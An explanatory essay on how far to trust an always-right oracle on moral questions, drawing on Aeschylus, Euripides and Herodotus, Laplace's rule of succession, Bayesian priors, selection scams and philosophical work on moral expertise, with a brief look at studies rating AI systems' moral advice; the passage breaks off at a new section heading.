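# Can an infallible oracle overrule human moral judgement? How far to trust a source that has always been right

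## What is an infallible oracle, and what would it mean for it to override moral judgement?

In philosophy, an oracle is a source that answers questions without showing its reasons. An infallible oracle is one that cannot be wrong. People would readily consult one about eclipses or missing ships, but moral questions raise a difficulty. Suppose an oracle that has always been right says that people have a duty to do something they find monstrous. Either the oracle has made its first mistake, or they are wrong about something they were almost certain of. Deciding which to believe, and what to do in the meantime, draws on probability theory, on the study of when to take an expert's word, and on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether there are moral truths and what they would consist in. It also raises the old political question of what gives anyone a right to be obeyed.

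### Orestes and Apollo's oracle

Greek tragedy treats this problem at length. When Agamemnon, king of Argos, comes home from the Trojan War, his wife Clytaemestra and her lover Aegisthus kill him. Apollo, the god who speaks through the oracle at Delphi, later orders Agamemnon's son Orestes to kill them both, which means killing his own mother. In Aeschylus's *Libation Bearers* (translated by Smyth, 1926), Orestes lists what Apollo has threatened if he refuses: ulcers, madness, exile and a friendless death. He also calls Apollo "the prophet who has never before been false".

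Orestes says he would have to do the deed even if he did not trust the oracle, because he grieves for his father, has lost his inheritance, and is ashamed that the conquerors of Troy should have such rulers. His resolve fails only when Clytaemestra shows him the breast that fed him, and he asks his companion Pylades whether to spare her. Pylades asks what would then become of Apollo's oracles and of the oath the two of them swore, and advises him to make enemies of all mankind sooner than of the gods. Orestes says that Pylades has won the argument, and kills her. His concession is odd, because Pylades never claims that killing one's mother is right.

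In the sequel, Aeschylus's *Eumenides* (translated by Smyth, 1926), the Furies, goddesses who avenge murdered kin, prosecute Orestes before a jury in Athens. Apollo appears for the defence and accepts responsibility for the killing. He tells the jurors that, as a prophet, he cannot lie, and that he has never said anything from his oracular throne that Zeus did not command. He then tells them to obey Zeus's will, because an oath is not more powerful than Zeus. The jurors have sworn to judge justly, so he is asking them to rank the source of the oracle above their sworn judgement. In a note, Smyth interprets the speech as moving all the moral responsibility to Zeus.

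The Furies ask why Zeus put his own father in chains if he cares so much about fathers. Apollo replies that chains can be removed but death can't be undone. He then argues that a mother is not a parent of her child, only a nurse to the father's seed. The jurors' votes are tied, which means acquittal under the rule the goddess Athena has laid down. If the jurors had all thought that the word of a prophet who cannot lie settled the question, none of them would have voted to convict.

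A few decades later, Euripides gave the story a more doubtful hero. In his *Electra* (translated by Coleridge, 1891), Orestes calls the oracle a great folly and says that his mother is someone "whom it is clearly wrong to kill". His sister Electra answers, "Where Apollo is a fool, who are the wise?" Orestes then suggests that a fiend may have spoken in the god's likeness, but Electra doubts that a fiend would sit on the holy tripod, the seat from which the oracle speaks. Orestes still cannot believe that the prophecy was a good one, but he goes in and kills his mother as it ordered.

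Orestes has raised two doubts, first whether Apollo spoke at all, and second whether what Apollo said was right. Apollo's record can't help with the first, because it supports the oracle only if Apollo was the speaker. At the end of the play, Euripides brings on a god who agrees with Orestes on the second, saying that Apollo is wise but the oracle he gave was not.

In Herodotus's *Histories* (translated by Godley, 1920), an oracle of Apollo told the people of the Greek city of Cyme to hand over Pactyes, a refugee who had come to them as a suppliant, to the Persians who wanted him dead. Aristodicus, a leading citizen, did not believe the answer and suspected the messengers of lying, so he went to the oracle himself. It gave him the same answer. He then began pulling the nesting birds out of the temple walls. When a voice from the shrine protested at this treatment of the god's suppliants,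 he asked how Apollo could protect his own suppliants but tell Cyme to surrender theirs. The god replied that he had given the order so that the people of Cyme would perish sooner for their impiety.

So Aristodicus was right about the refugee, and the oracle had made no mistake either, because it had issued an order, and orders are neither true nor false. A source that knows everything about right and wrong may still tell people to do wrong for its own purposes, so it is better to think about an oracle that answers questions than one that gives commands.

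### What "always right" can mean

People who call a source always right may mean only that nobody has caught it in a mistake, that it has never made one, or that it could not make one. Suppose a woman calls ten coin tosses, and a friend checks seven and finds them all right. Nobody has caught her in an error, but she may have missed one of the other three. Even if she got those right too, and so has never erred, she was guessing and has an even chance of missing the eleventh.

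An *infallible* source is one that could not be wrong, whereas a source with a *perfect record* has been right every time anyone could check. Hearers have only the record to go on. A speaker in Plutarch's *De Pythiae oraculis* (translated by Babbitt, 1936), a dialogue about the priestess at Delphi, appeals to that record when he says that her language is straight in relation to the truth but remains open to scrutiny, and that "as yet it has afforded no proof of its being wrong".

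That "as yet" is honest, but the same speech also shows how a record can be kept clean. The oracle sent Battus to found a colony in Africa. He settled on an island instead, did badly, and came back to complain, and the god answered with sarcastic verses about people who know Africa better without having been there. Plutarch's speaker counts the episode among the mistakes made by founders of colonies. That may be right, but if the hearer takes the blame whenever things go wrong, nothing can ever count against the oracle. Vague answers also protect the record. Delphi supposedly told King Croesus that a great empire would fall if he crossed the river Halys to make war, a prediction that would come true whichever side lost. The 1,000 answers in a perfect record are therefore evidence of reliability only if each question had a definite answer and somebody other than the oracle's supporters decided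 whether it was right.

Willard-Kyle's *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* defines infallibility for individual propositions. A proposition is infallible for a person if that person could not possibly believe it falsely. By this definition, every mathematical truth is infallible even for infants, because it could not have been false. The philosopher William Alston's older definition, which Willard-Kyle also discusses, covers a whole subject. Someone is infallible about a subject if none of the beliefs they form about it could be mistaken. An oracle needs this stronger property because it has to get the answer right, whatever the correct answer is.

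An infallible oracle may still lack insight. Willard-Kyle describes a believer who cannot be wrong about how a coin will land, but only because a friendly demon makes it land however the believer expects.

Infallibility is easily confused with sincerity and with incorrigibility. Apollo tells the jury that he cannot lie, but a sincere prophet can still be mistaken. A claim is *incorrigible*, on one definition, if nothing could count as showing the speaker to be wrong. Willard-Kyle observes that such a claim may still be false. This possibility is a serious worry for moral claims, though it is remote for claims about eclipses, which everyone can check by looking at the sky.

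### What "override" can mean

An oracle might overrule a person's judgement by changing what the person believes, by changing what the person ought to do, or by having a right to the person's obedience. Suppose a patient thinks that one harmless virus has given her a cold, and her doctor tells her it was another. She changes her mind about the virus but still goes home to rest, as she had planned. If the doctor finds pneumonia instead, what she ought to do also changes, because she should now take antibiotics. The doctor still has no right to her obedience, so not taking them would be foolish but not disobedient.

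Someone has *theoretical authority* when their judgement is a reason for others to believe the same thing. The entry on authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example. *Practical authority* makes a person's directives reasons for others to act, and it does not require knowing more than they do. A driver may be sure that a police officer's diversion is pointless and still have to follow it.

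The Orestes plays contain examples of all of this. Electra tries to change what her brother believes with her retort about Apollo and the wise, but she fails. Pylades changes what Orestes does without addressing what is true. Apollo seeks the jury's obedience, and within a few lines he moves from saying he cannot lie to telling the jurors whom to obey. Being right about everything would make him an excellent witness, but it would take a further argument to show that he has authority over anyone.

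Even when a moral verdict is about what somebody ought to do, believing it doesn't always justify acting on it, because belief comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Someone whose credence that a certain killing is her duty rises from almost nothing to 0.6 has changed her mind enormously. It may still be wrong for her to go ahead, because she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she would be committing murder.

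### Deferring about facts and deferring about morals

To *defer* is to adopt a view because somebody else holds it, without judging the reasons for it. People often defer on moral questions to someone who knows more about the situation. Someone who has never followed a distant war may accept a well-informed friend's word that it is unjust, because the friend knows who attacked whom and what happened to the villages. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) calls this impure, or empirical, moral deference. *Pure moral deference* is deferring to another person's moral judgement when that person has no advantage in non-moral facts.

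Philosophers' unease is mostly about the pure kind. Fileva distinguishes two sources of it. Some critics think that there are no moral experts, or that nobody can tell who they are. Others accept that a reliable witness could give us moral knowledge but think we still shouldn't form our moral beliefs that way. A long enough perfect record on moral questions, if anyone could establish one, would partly answer the first objection but not the second.

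When an oracle gives no reasons, its hearer cannot tell whether it knows more facts or has better moral judgement. It might say that a person ought to die because it has foreseen a plague that only this death will prevent. A hearer who knew about the plague might reluctantly agree, in which case the disagreement was about facts rather than morality. If the oracle takes further questions, the hearer can check by first asking whether others will die if this person lives, and whether this person has done anything to deserve death. If the answers reveal no hidden catastrophe or crime and the verdict stands, accepting it comes close to pure moral deference.

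When an oracle explains its judgement, people can examine its reasons, as the jurors could after Apollo's speech about parenthood. He claimed that the mother merely nurses the father's seed, which is false as biology. If he had said only that the killing was just, the jurors could have wondered what he knew that they did not.

### What there is for an oracle to be right about

All this assumes that moral questions have right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Naturalism* defines *moral realism* as the view that there are objective moral facts, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. Naturalists add that these facts belong to the natural world. *Non-naturalists* are moral realists who hold that moral properties are not natural properties of any kind. The encyclopedia's entry *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes their view, very roughly, as the idea that moral philosophy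 is fundamentally independent of the natural sciences. G. E. Moore is the standard example of a non-naturalist, although he later admitted that his early attempts to explain the term "non-natural" were untenable.

Under moral realism, the idea of a moral oracle seems almost ordinary. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's 2011 argument that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them. Deferring to those people should then seem no stranger than deferring to someone about geography, but it does seem stranger, and McGrath treats this as a puzzle for realists. If moral facts are instead products of people's attitudes, an infallible oracle would be reporting on attitudes, and its hearers could ask whose. If there are no moral facts, the oracle has nothing to be right about.

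### The oracle and the child

The example used throughout is an oracle that has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, all correctly. Someone then asks it whether a certain innocent child ought to be killed, and it answers yes without giving reasons.

The example removes much of what complicates the case of Orestes. The oracle threatens nobody, and the hearer has no father to avenge and no inheritance to recover. The child has harmed no one, so the case is closer to that of Isaac, the son God tells Abraham to sacrifice, than to Clytaemestra's. The oracle has also answered a question, so what it says is either true or false, unlike Apollo's order to the people of Cyme. Its answer is a *monstrous verdict*, a moral answer that the hearer is almost certain is false. Before asking, the hearer's credence that the child ought to be killed was very close to 0.

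The oracle's *reliability*, by contrast, is the probability that its answer to a question of a given kind is right. The hearer has to estimate this from the oracle's record. How high the estimate should be after 1,000 correct answers depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the questions were about. A source may be very reliable on tides and shipwrecks but no better than anyone else at judging whom it is right to kill.

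## How much does an unbroken record of right answers prove?

Someone who answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. The oracle's record therefore rules out guesswork, so long as nobody has tampered with it. It does not rule out an error rate of one in 5,000, because an oracle with that rate would still answer all 1,000 questions correctly about four times in five. The record is therefore much better evidence that the next answer will be right than that the oracle never errs.

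### The chance that the next answer is wrong

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of another success after an unbroken run. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated by Truscott and Emory, 1902) introduces the method with an urn that holds two balls, each either black or white. Somebody draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws a white ball again. If both balls are white, two white draws were certain. If only one is white, the chance of two white draws was 1/4. Laplace treats the two possibilities as equally likely beforehand, so they now have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. A third white draw is certain in the first case and has an even chance in the second, so its overall probability is 4/5 + 1/10, or 9/10.

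An oracle's reliability could be anything from 0 to 1, and Laplace's assumption is that every value is equally likely before the first answer. An oracle with reliability r has a chance of rⁿ of getting n answers right in a row. Averaged over all values of r, that chance is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 right answers in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that an oracle with n right answers will get the next one right:

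(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the *rule of succession*. After 1,000 right answers it gives 1,001/1,002, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of a mistake.

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. The rule is for people who know nothing except the number of past successes, and Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

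The inference from past answers to future ones also requires the oracle's reliability to stay the same from one question to the next. Laplace remarks that if someone changes the coin at every throw, we can learn nothing about future throws from past ones. Given a fixed reliability, the answers must also be independent of each other. An oracle that has one harbour's tide table will answer 1,000 questions about that harbour correctly, but those answers count as only one success.

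### An upper limit on the error rate

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has never yet gone wrong. Some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole surgery when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which reminded readers of the *rule of three*. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n.

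The 3 comes from a short calculation. If an oracle has a chance p of being wrong on each question, its chance of getting n questions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 right answers the limit is 0.3%.

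This means that an oracle with an error rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this oracle's error rate is below 0.3%. That conclusion requires an assumption about how likely each error rate was before the record was seen. Laplace's assumption, that all error rates were equally likely, happens to give nearly the same limit, but other assumptions give different ones.

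*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the starting assumption can matter. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before taking images. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But if a doctor expects the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and is 95% sure beforehand that its risk is below 0.75%, then after the 167 patients the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. A starting assumption about an oracle is harder to justify, because nobody has an older oracle to compare it with.

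Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the problem because Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The programme's roughly 13,000 previous results had all been correct negatives. Only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the perfect record had meant that the test never gave false alarms, Casey would certainly have been ill. If the false-alarm rate is instead set at the rule of three's upper limit, the probability that she was ill is below 2%. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and his colleagues settled on a rate of 1 in 14,000, which makes the probability about 5%.

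So a test that had never been wrong was probably wrong about Casey, because the test's mistakes, though rare, were much more common than the disorder. A monstrous verdict from an oracle calls for the same kind of calculation. Assuming the worst about a source isn't always cautious, because parents who overestimate the rate of false alarms will take a real warning too lightly.

An oracle may also have made mistakes that nobody noticed. When a drug trial reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. If the people checking an oracle notice only half of its mistakes, the 0.3% limit applies only to that half, and the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%.

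### Could the oracle be infallible?

If Laplace's assumption is right, the oracle is certain to make a mistake eventually. The assumption spreads belief evenly over infinitely many possible reliabilities, so it gives zero probability to a reliability of exactly 1, and no number of right answers can raise a probability that starts at zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that after n right answers, the chance that the next m will all be right is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). An oracle with 1,000 right answers therefore has only an even chance of giving another 1,001 without a mistake.

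Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, admitted in 1847 that this sort of result was "at variance with all our notions", but he thought it was correct for someone who knew only the count. He said people's notions also draw on other knowledge, such as their long experience that nature follows uniform laws.

A record of right answers can support the claim that a source is infallible only if we give that claim some probability at the start. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea of doing this for general laws to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane applied the idea by putting a lump of probability on one exact value and spreading the rest smoothly over the others.

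Haldane's example came from plant genetics. Two genes picked at random from the plant *Primula sinensis* have an 11/12 chance of being on different chromosomes, in which case the expected proportion of "cross-overs" among the offspring is exactly one half. If they are on the same chromosome, the proportion could be anything below that. Haldane calculated that a family of 400 seedlings with 160 cross-overs would cut the probability of different chromosomes from 11/12 to less than 3%. The probability given to an exact value can therefore fall as well as rise. If that value is perfect reliability, one definite mistake reduces its probability to zero.

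Suppose a hearer starts by thinking there is a 1% chance that the oracle never errs, and spreads the other 99% evenly over all reliabilities, as Laplace did. An oracle that never errs is certain to get 1,000 answers out of 1,000 right. A fallible one, averaged over the even spread, has a 1/1,001 chance of doing so. The record is therefore 1,001 times as probable if the oracle never errs. Statisticians call this ratio the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by it gives odds of 1,001 to 99, which is a probability of 1,001/1,100, or 91%.

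The next answer can be wrong only if the oracle is fallible, which now has a probability of 9%. In that case, by Laplace's rule, the chance of a mistake is 1/1,002. Multiplying the two gives about 0.00009, or 1 in 11,000. The general formula, for a starting probability P that the oracle never errs, is

(1 − P)/((n + 2)(nP + 1))

Haldane printed the formula with a numerator of 1 instead of 1 − P. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this can't be right, because someone who was certain there would be no exceptions would still have to expect them.

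The starting 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Probability at the start that the oracle never errs | Probability after 1,000 right answers | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,004,000 |
| 10% | 99.1% | 1 in 112,000 |
| 1% | 91% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,003 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,002 |

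Two reasonable people could start by giving the oracle a 10% and a 0.1% chance of being infallible. After the same 1,000 right answers, the first would be nearly sure that it never errs and the second would be about 50% sure. But people who consult an oracle about one question don't need it to be infallible, because both of these people would be very confident that its next answer would be right, and so would someone who had ruled out infallibility from the start.

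The result also depends on how reliable the hearer expects a fallible oracle to be. The even spread puts half of the 99% probability of fallibility on oracles that do worse than a coin, which 1,000 right answers rule out. Suppose the hearer instead expects a fallible oracle to be right about 99% of the time on average. With one natural spread, from a family that Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss, the Bayes factor drops from 1,001 to 11. The probability that the oracle is infallible then rises only from 1% to 10%, and the chance that the next answer is wrong is about 1 in 1,200. The record is weaker evidence here because good but fallible oracles would often have produced it too. For example, an oracle that was right 99.99% of the time would have had a 90% chance of getting all 1,000 answers right.

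Even the 91% is only the probability that the oracle never errs on questions like these, not the probability that it is infallible. We can't tell by counting successes whether an oracle is unable to make mistakes or just never makes any.

### How a perfect record can mislead

All of these calculations assume that the order of the answers doesn't matter and that the next question comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, a property probability theorists call *exchangeability*. The calculations also assume that the hearer has seen the whole record. Either assumption can fail in practice.

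A swindler can produce a perfect record by choosing who sees it. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He drops the 512 who got the wrong prediction and divides the rest in the same way for the next one. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions. Using Laplace's rule, that person would put the chance that the next prediction is correct at 11/12, but it is still one half.

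Ransom (2021) reports in *Scams and Cons* that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had often heard this scheme told as a parable but could not find anyone who had done it. The closest he found was a performance by the illusionist Derren Brown. According to the blog Evolving Thoughts, Brown divided several thousand people into six groups and gave each group a different horse in a six-horse race. Giving one person five correct predictions in a row would have required 7,776 people at the start. The blog also describes an honest version by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who could hold a knockout tournament among 1,024 friends and so promise to produce someone who had just won ten coin tosses in a row.

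The trick can't easily explain 1,000 right answers, because the swindler would need about 10³⁰¹ people. Selection among competent sources is a more realistic worry. An oracle that errs once in 200 answers has about a 1 in 150 chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake. If there were 150 such oracles, one of them would probably have a perfect record, and everybody would consult that one. An oracle's attendants could also lose the answers that turned out wrong. The remedy is to choose the oracle and the questions in advance and keep every answer.

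Vague answers that fit any outcome should not count as evidence, because any source would have got them right. Each has a Bayes factor of 1. If 900 of the oracle's 1,000 answers were like that, only 100 would count. The hearer who began 1% confident that the oracle never errs should then be about 50% confident, with a 1 in 200 chance that its next definite answer is wrong.

An oracle might also know all the answers and give them honestly until it has enough to gain from lying. Herodotus's *Histories*, in the translation by Sawlivich, Nagy and colleagues, tells how Peisistratos, who had won a good reputation in a war against Megara, deceived the Athenians. He wounded himself and his mules, drove into the marketplace as if he had just escaped from his enemies, and asked the people for a bodyguard. They gave him men with clubs, and he used them to seize the acropolis and make himself tyrant.

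More right answers can't distinguish an honest oracle from a patient liar, because both give the same answers until the liar has something to gain by lying. Suppose the hearer starts with a 1% chance that the oracle never errs, a 1% chance that it lies only when it would gain by it, and the other 98% spread evenly over all possible rates of accuracy. After 1,000 right answers on matters where lying would have gained nothing, the first two possibilities have each risen to about 48%. To tell them apart, the hearer needs to know what the oracle wants, or to test it on questions where it has something to gain by lying.

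The last danger is that a new question may differ from the old ones. Bertrand Russell (1912), in *On Induction*, describes a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, until one day he wrings its neck. After 100 breakfasts, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of another at 101/102. But that calculation left out that the man was feeding the chicken in order to eat it, so each breakfast brought its death nearer.

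Russell thought that repeated success could make another success almost certain, but never completely certain. He also pointed out that a probability depends on all the information a person has. Someone who has seen many white swans may reasonably expect all swans to be white, but those sightings are weaker evidence if that person also knows that colour varies a lot within many species.

A hearer who asks the oracle about the child should make a similar allowance. If the 1,000 questions were about tides and shipwrecks, the oracle's skill may not extend to morality. Suppose the hearer is 99% sure that it does, and thinks that otherwise the oracle would do no better than a coin toss. The 1% doubt adds a 0.5% chance of error, so the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 200. Another million right answers about tides would hardly lower that chance, though right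 answers to moral questions would, if anyone could score them.

### Croesus tests the oracles

Herodotus says that Croesus, the king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, tested which oracles told the truth before asking whether to attack the rising power of Persia. He sent messengers to seven oracles with instructions to ask, on the hundredth day after leaving his capital, Sardis, what he was doing at that moment, and to write down the reply. That day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, because he thought nobody could guess it. The priestess at Delphi replied in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze below and bronze above.

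This was a good test against guesswork. Croesus set a question with one definite answer, knew that answer, and read all the replies. Picking the best of seven oracles only slightly weakens the result. Even if a guesser had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on the recipe, the chance that at least one of seven would do so was only about 0.7%. But this was a single success, about something that was already happening. The test could not show that Delphi would be as accurate about the outcome of a war, or that it would be as forthcoming, since an oracle hoping for a king's gifts had good reason to answer a test question well.

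Croesus concluded that Delphi was a true oracle, and believed the same of the oracle of Amphiaraos, though Herodotus could not find out what it had answered. He sent Delphi gifts including a lion of refined gold and 117 bricks of gold and gold alloy. Then he asked both oracles whether to march against the Persians and whether to look for allies. Both replied that if he marched he would destroy a great empire, and advised him to make friends with the most powerful of the Greeks. He was overjoyed, and gave every man in Delphi two gold coins.

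Croesus went back to Delphi to ask whether his reign would be long. The priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, the people whose empire the Persian king Cyrus had taken over. He took this to mean that it would never happen, so he allied himself with Sparta and invaded. After an indecisive battle he went home and dismissed most of his troops for the winter. Cyrus followed him and took Sardis after a fourteen-day siege, so the great empire that Croesus destroyed was his own.

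With Cyrus's permission, Croesus sent his chains to Delphi and asked whether the god made a habit of deceiving those who treated him well. The priestess answered that he should have sent again to ask which empire was meant. The mule, she said, was Cyrus, whose mother was a Median princess and whose father was a Persian of lower rank. Croesus accepted that the mistake was his and not the god's.

Croesus may have given in too easily. Arieti, in a commentary on Herodotus, grants that the prophecy looks ambiguous by itself, but argues that the advice about allies made it clearly refer to the Persian empire. If so, Croesus understood the prophecy and it was false. If the priestess was right that it could refer to either empire, any fortune-teller could have made it. The prophecy doesn't add a right answer to Delphi's record on either reading.

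## Could anyone check that an oracle is right about morality?

Croesus could check Delphi's answer about the cauldron because he knew what was in it. Nobody can check in the same way whether a killing is wrong. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, raised this difficulty in 2008. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* quotes her remark that experts are easiest to identify when we have "some kind of independent check" that is not itself controversial. McGrath thinks we have no such check for moral expertise.

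In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath explains why moral expertise is hard to check. When a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, anyone can step outside and find out whether it was right, without knowing any meteorology. Cobblers may disagree about how to make a shoe, but their customers can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last. McGrath then compares two moral philosophers, Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard. Singer is a utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone it affects. Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, who held that it is wrong to act on a principle that one could not will everybody to follow. They will give different answers to some questions, and we have to use our own moral judgement to decide which of them is right. McGrath concludes only that evidence about who the moral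 experts are is much harder to get than evidence about forecasters, not that we have none.

### The credentials problem

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi named a related difficulty the *credentials problem*. People who need advice on a hard moral question can't tell whether the advice is correct, because anyone who could tell wouldn't need an adviser. Moral experts may still exist. As Lackey points out, when two camps disagree, one may be reliably right, but the rest of us don't know which. Similarly, an infallible moral oracle could be giving answers in public, and its hearers might be unable to distinguish it from an unreliable adviser.

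Suppose a hearer marks the oracle's moral answers by comparing them with her own. Let h be the probability that she is right about a yes-or-no question of this kind, and r the probability that the oracle is. If their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

rh + (1 − r)(1 − h)

If a hearer is right about 90% of yes-or-no moral questions, she will agree with an infallible oracle on about 900 out of 1,000, and with a coin on about 500. So agreement is some evidence that a source is reliable when the hearer is a good judge. But she will also mark the infallible oracle wrong about 100 times, and she will be mistaken each time. A flatterer who repeats her opinions will score 1,000. When a fallible person finds no mistakes in a source's answers to many hard moral questions, the source has probably copied her errors.

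Hearers with bad moral judgement fare worse. If a hearer is right only 40% of the time, she will agree with an infallible oracle on about 400 of 1,000 questions and with an oracle that is always wrong on about 600, so she would choose the one that is always wrong. Pierson says in the interview that a person with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one, but a person with terrible moral judgement will pick advisers who share it.

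### Coming round to the oracle's view

McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, which Pierson and Gibert quote, suggests a better test. If someone has often disagreed with a friend about moral questions, and more often than not has later come to accept the friend's view after further reflection, experience or discussion, she may reasonably think that the friend is more likely to be right about the questions on which they still disagree.

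This test counts only disagreements, so a flatterer can't pass it. But the hearer still judges whether the oracle was right, and people change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones. After ten years in a cult, for example, a recruit will also have come to share most of the leader's opinions.

A sealed test would rule out that kind of influence. The oracle answers 100 disputed moral questions, somebody locks the answers away, and the hearer reads them twenty years later. Suppose that 40 of the answers contradict what he believed at the start, and that he now accepts 35 of those and still accepts the other 60. This would show only that the oracle knew how his opinions would change, which is a fact about psychology. An oracle that can foresee shipwrecks might foresee that too. The result is evidence of moral knowledge only if his opinions improved over the twenty years, and he has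 to judge that by the opinions he holds now.

Whole societies also change their minds. McGrath mentions that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women. Both were utilitarians, and Pierson notes that utilitarians often cite this history as evidence for their theory. McGrath agrees that it counts in their favour, though she would want to compare it with the record of Kantians and others. A fair comparison would also include the utilitarian proposals that later generations rejected.

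McGrath sees that utilitarians could take this argument further. Critics object that utilitarianism would allow a surgeon to cut up one healthy patient and give his organs to five others. A utilitarian could answer that people object only because utilitarians have again reached the right view before everyone else. Pierson doubts that any utilitarian would say this, and expects them to use their record to argue for giving more weight to future people. Still, the reply about the surgeon has the same form as an argument for believing the oracle about the child.

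### Agreement among many judges

McGrath says that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. Agreement is strong evidence in the right conditions. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Anyone who wants to check the oracle against a vote must therefore already know that the voters are better than chance on questions of this kind. The voters must also have made up their minds separately, which is doubtful if they all grew up with the same moral teaching.

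Putting an oracle's moral judgements to a vote is least useful when most people are wrong. McGrath observes that when a society accepts a wrongful practice, many otherwise good people take part in it, which looks like evidence that the practice is acceptable. If an oracle had condemned slavery in a slave-owning society, most of the free population would have said it was mistaken.

In practice, moral philosophers have not converged. McGrath's 2008 paper argues that controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge. It counts a belief as controversial if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that person is mistaken than to think you are. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* replies that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably think their opponents are more likely to be wrong. If that is right, we could check some of an oracle's moral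 answers before everyone agrees on them, but the opponents would probably not accept the results.

Researchers have asked people to rate the moral answers of AI systems. Delphi, a 2021 program named after the Greek sanctuary, learned from millions of moral judgements made by Americans. Raters found 92.1% of its answers accurate, compared with 52.3% for the language model GPT-3, but as an article in Nautilus points out, accuracy in this test meant matching human morality, which may differ from what is actually right. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice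 on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a companion study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by the older GPT-3.5-turbo slightly higher than those by other people. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may account for part of its advantage. The ratings measure which advice people prefer, and people who need moral advice may prefer the wrong advice.

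### Arguing well

An examiner can mark a philosophy essay without knowing the answer to its question. Singer has proposed identifying moral experts in a similar way, by whether they reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the non-moral facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors easily meet these criteria, yet they disagree about all kinds of moral questions. If ten of them split evenly on a yes-or-no question, five are wrong, so the group has done no better than chance on that question.

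The epistemologist Alvin Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions, which Lackey discusses, helps to explain this. Whether abortion is wrong is a primary question. Secondary questions are about the state of the evidence and arguments, and there is more agreement about them. Most philosophers accept, for instance, that the mother's rights and the status of the fetus are central to the debate. An examiner can establish that a candidate knows the arguments on both sides, but the candidate may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Cholbi also requires a moral expert to hold the correct moral theory and use it to support the advice. To apply that test, a hearer would have to know which theory is correct.

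We can't examine an oracle this way if it gives no reasons. It could answer secondary questions, such as what the best objection to a view is, but a good answer would show only that it knew the debate.

### From tides to morals

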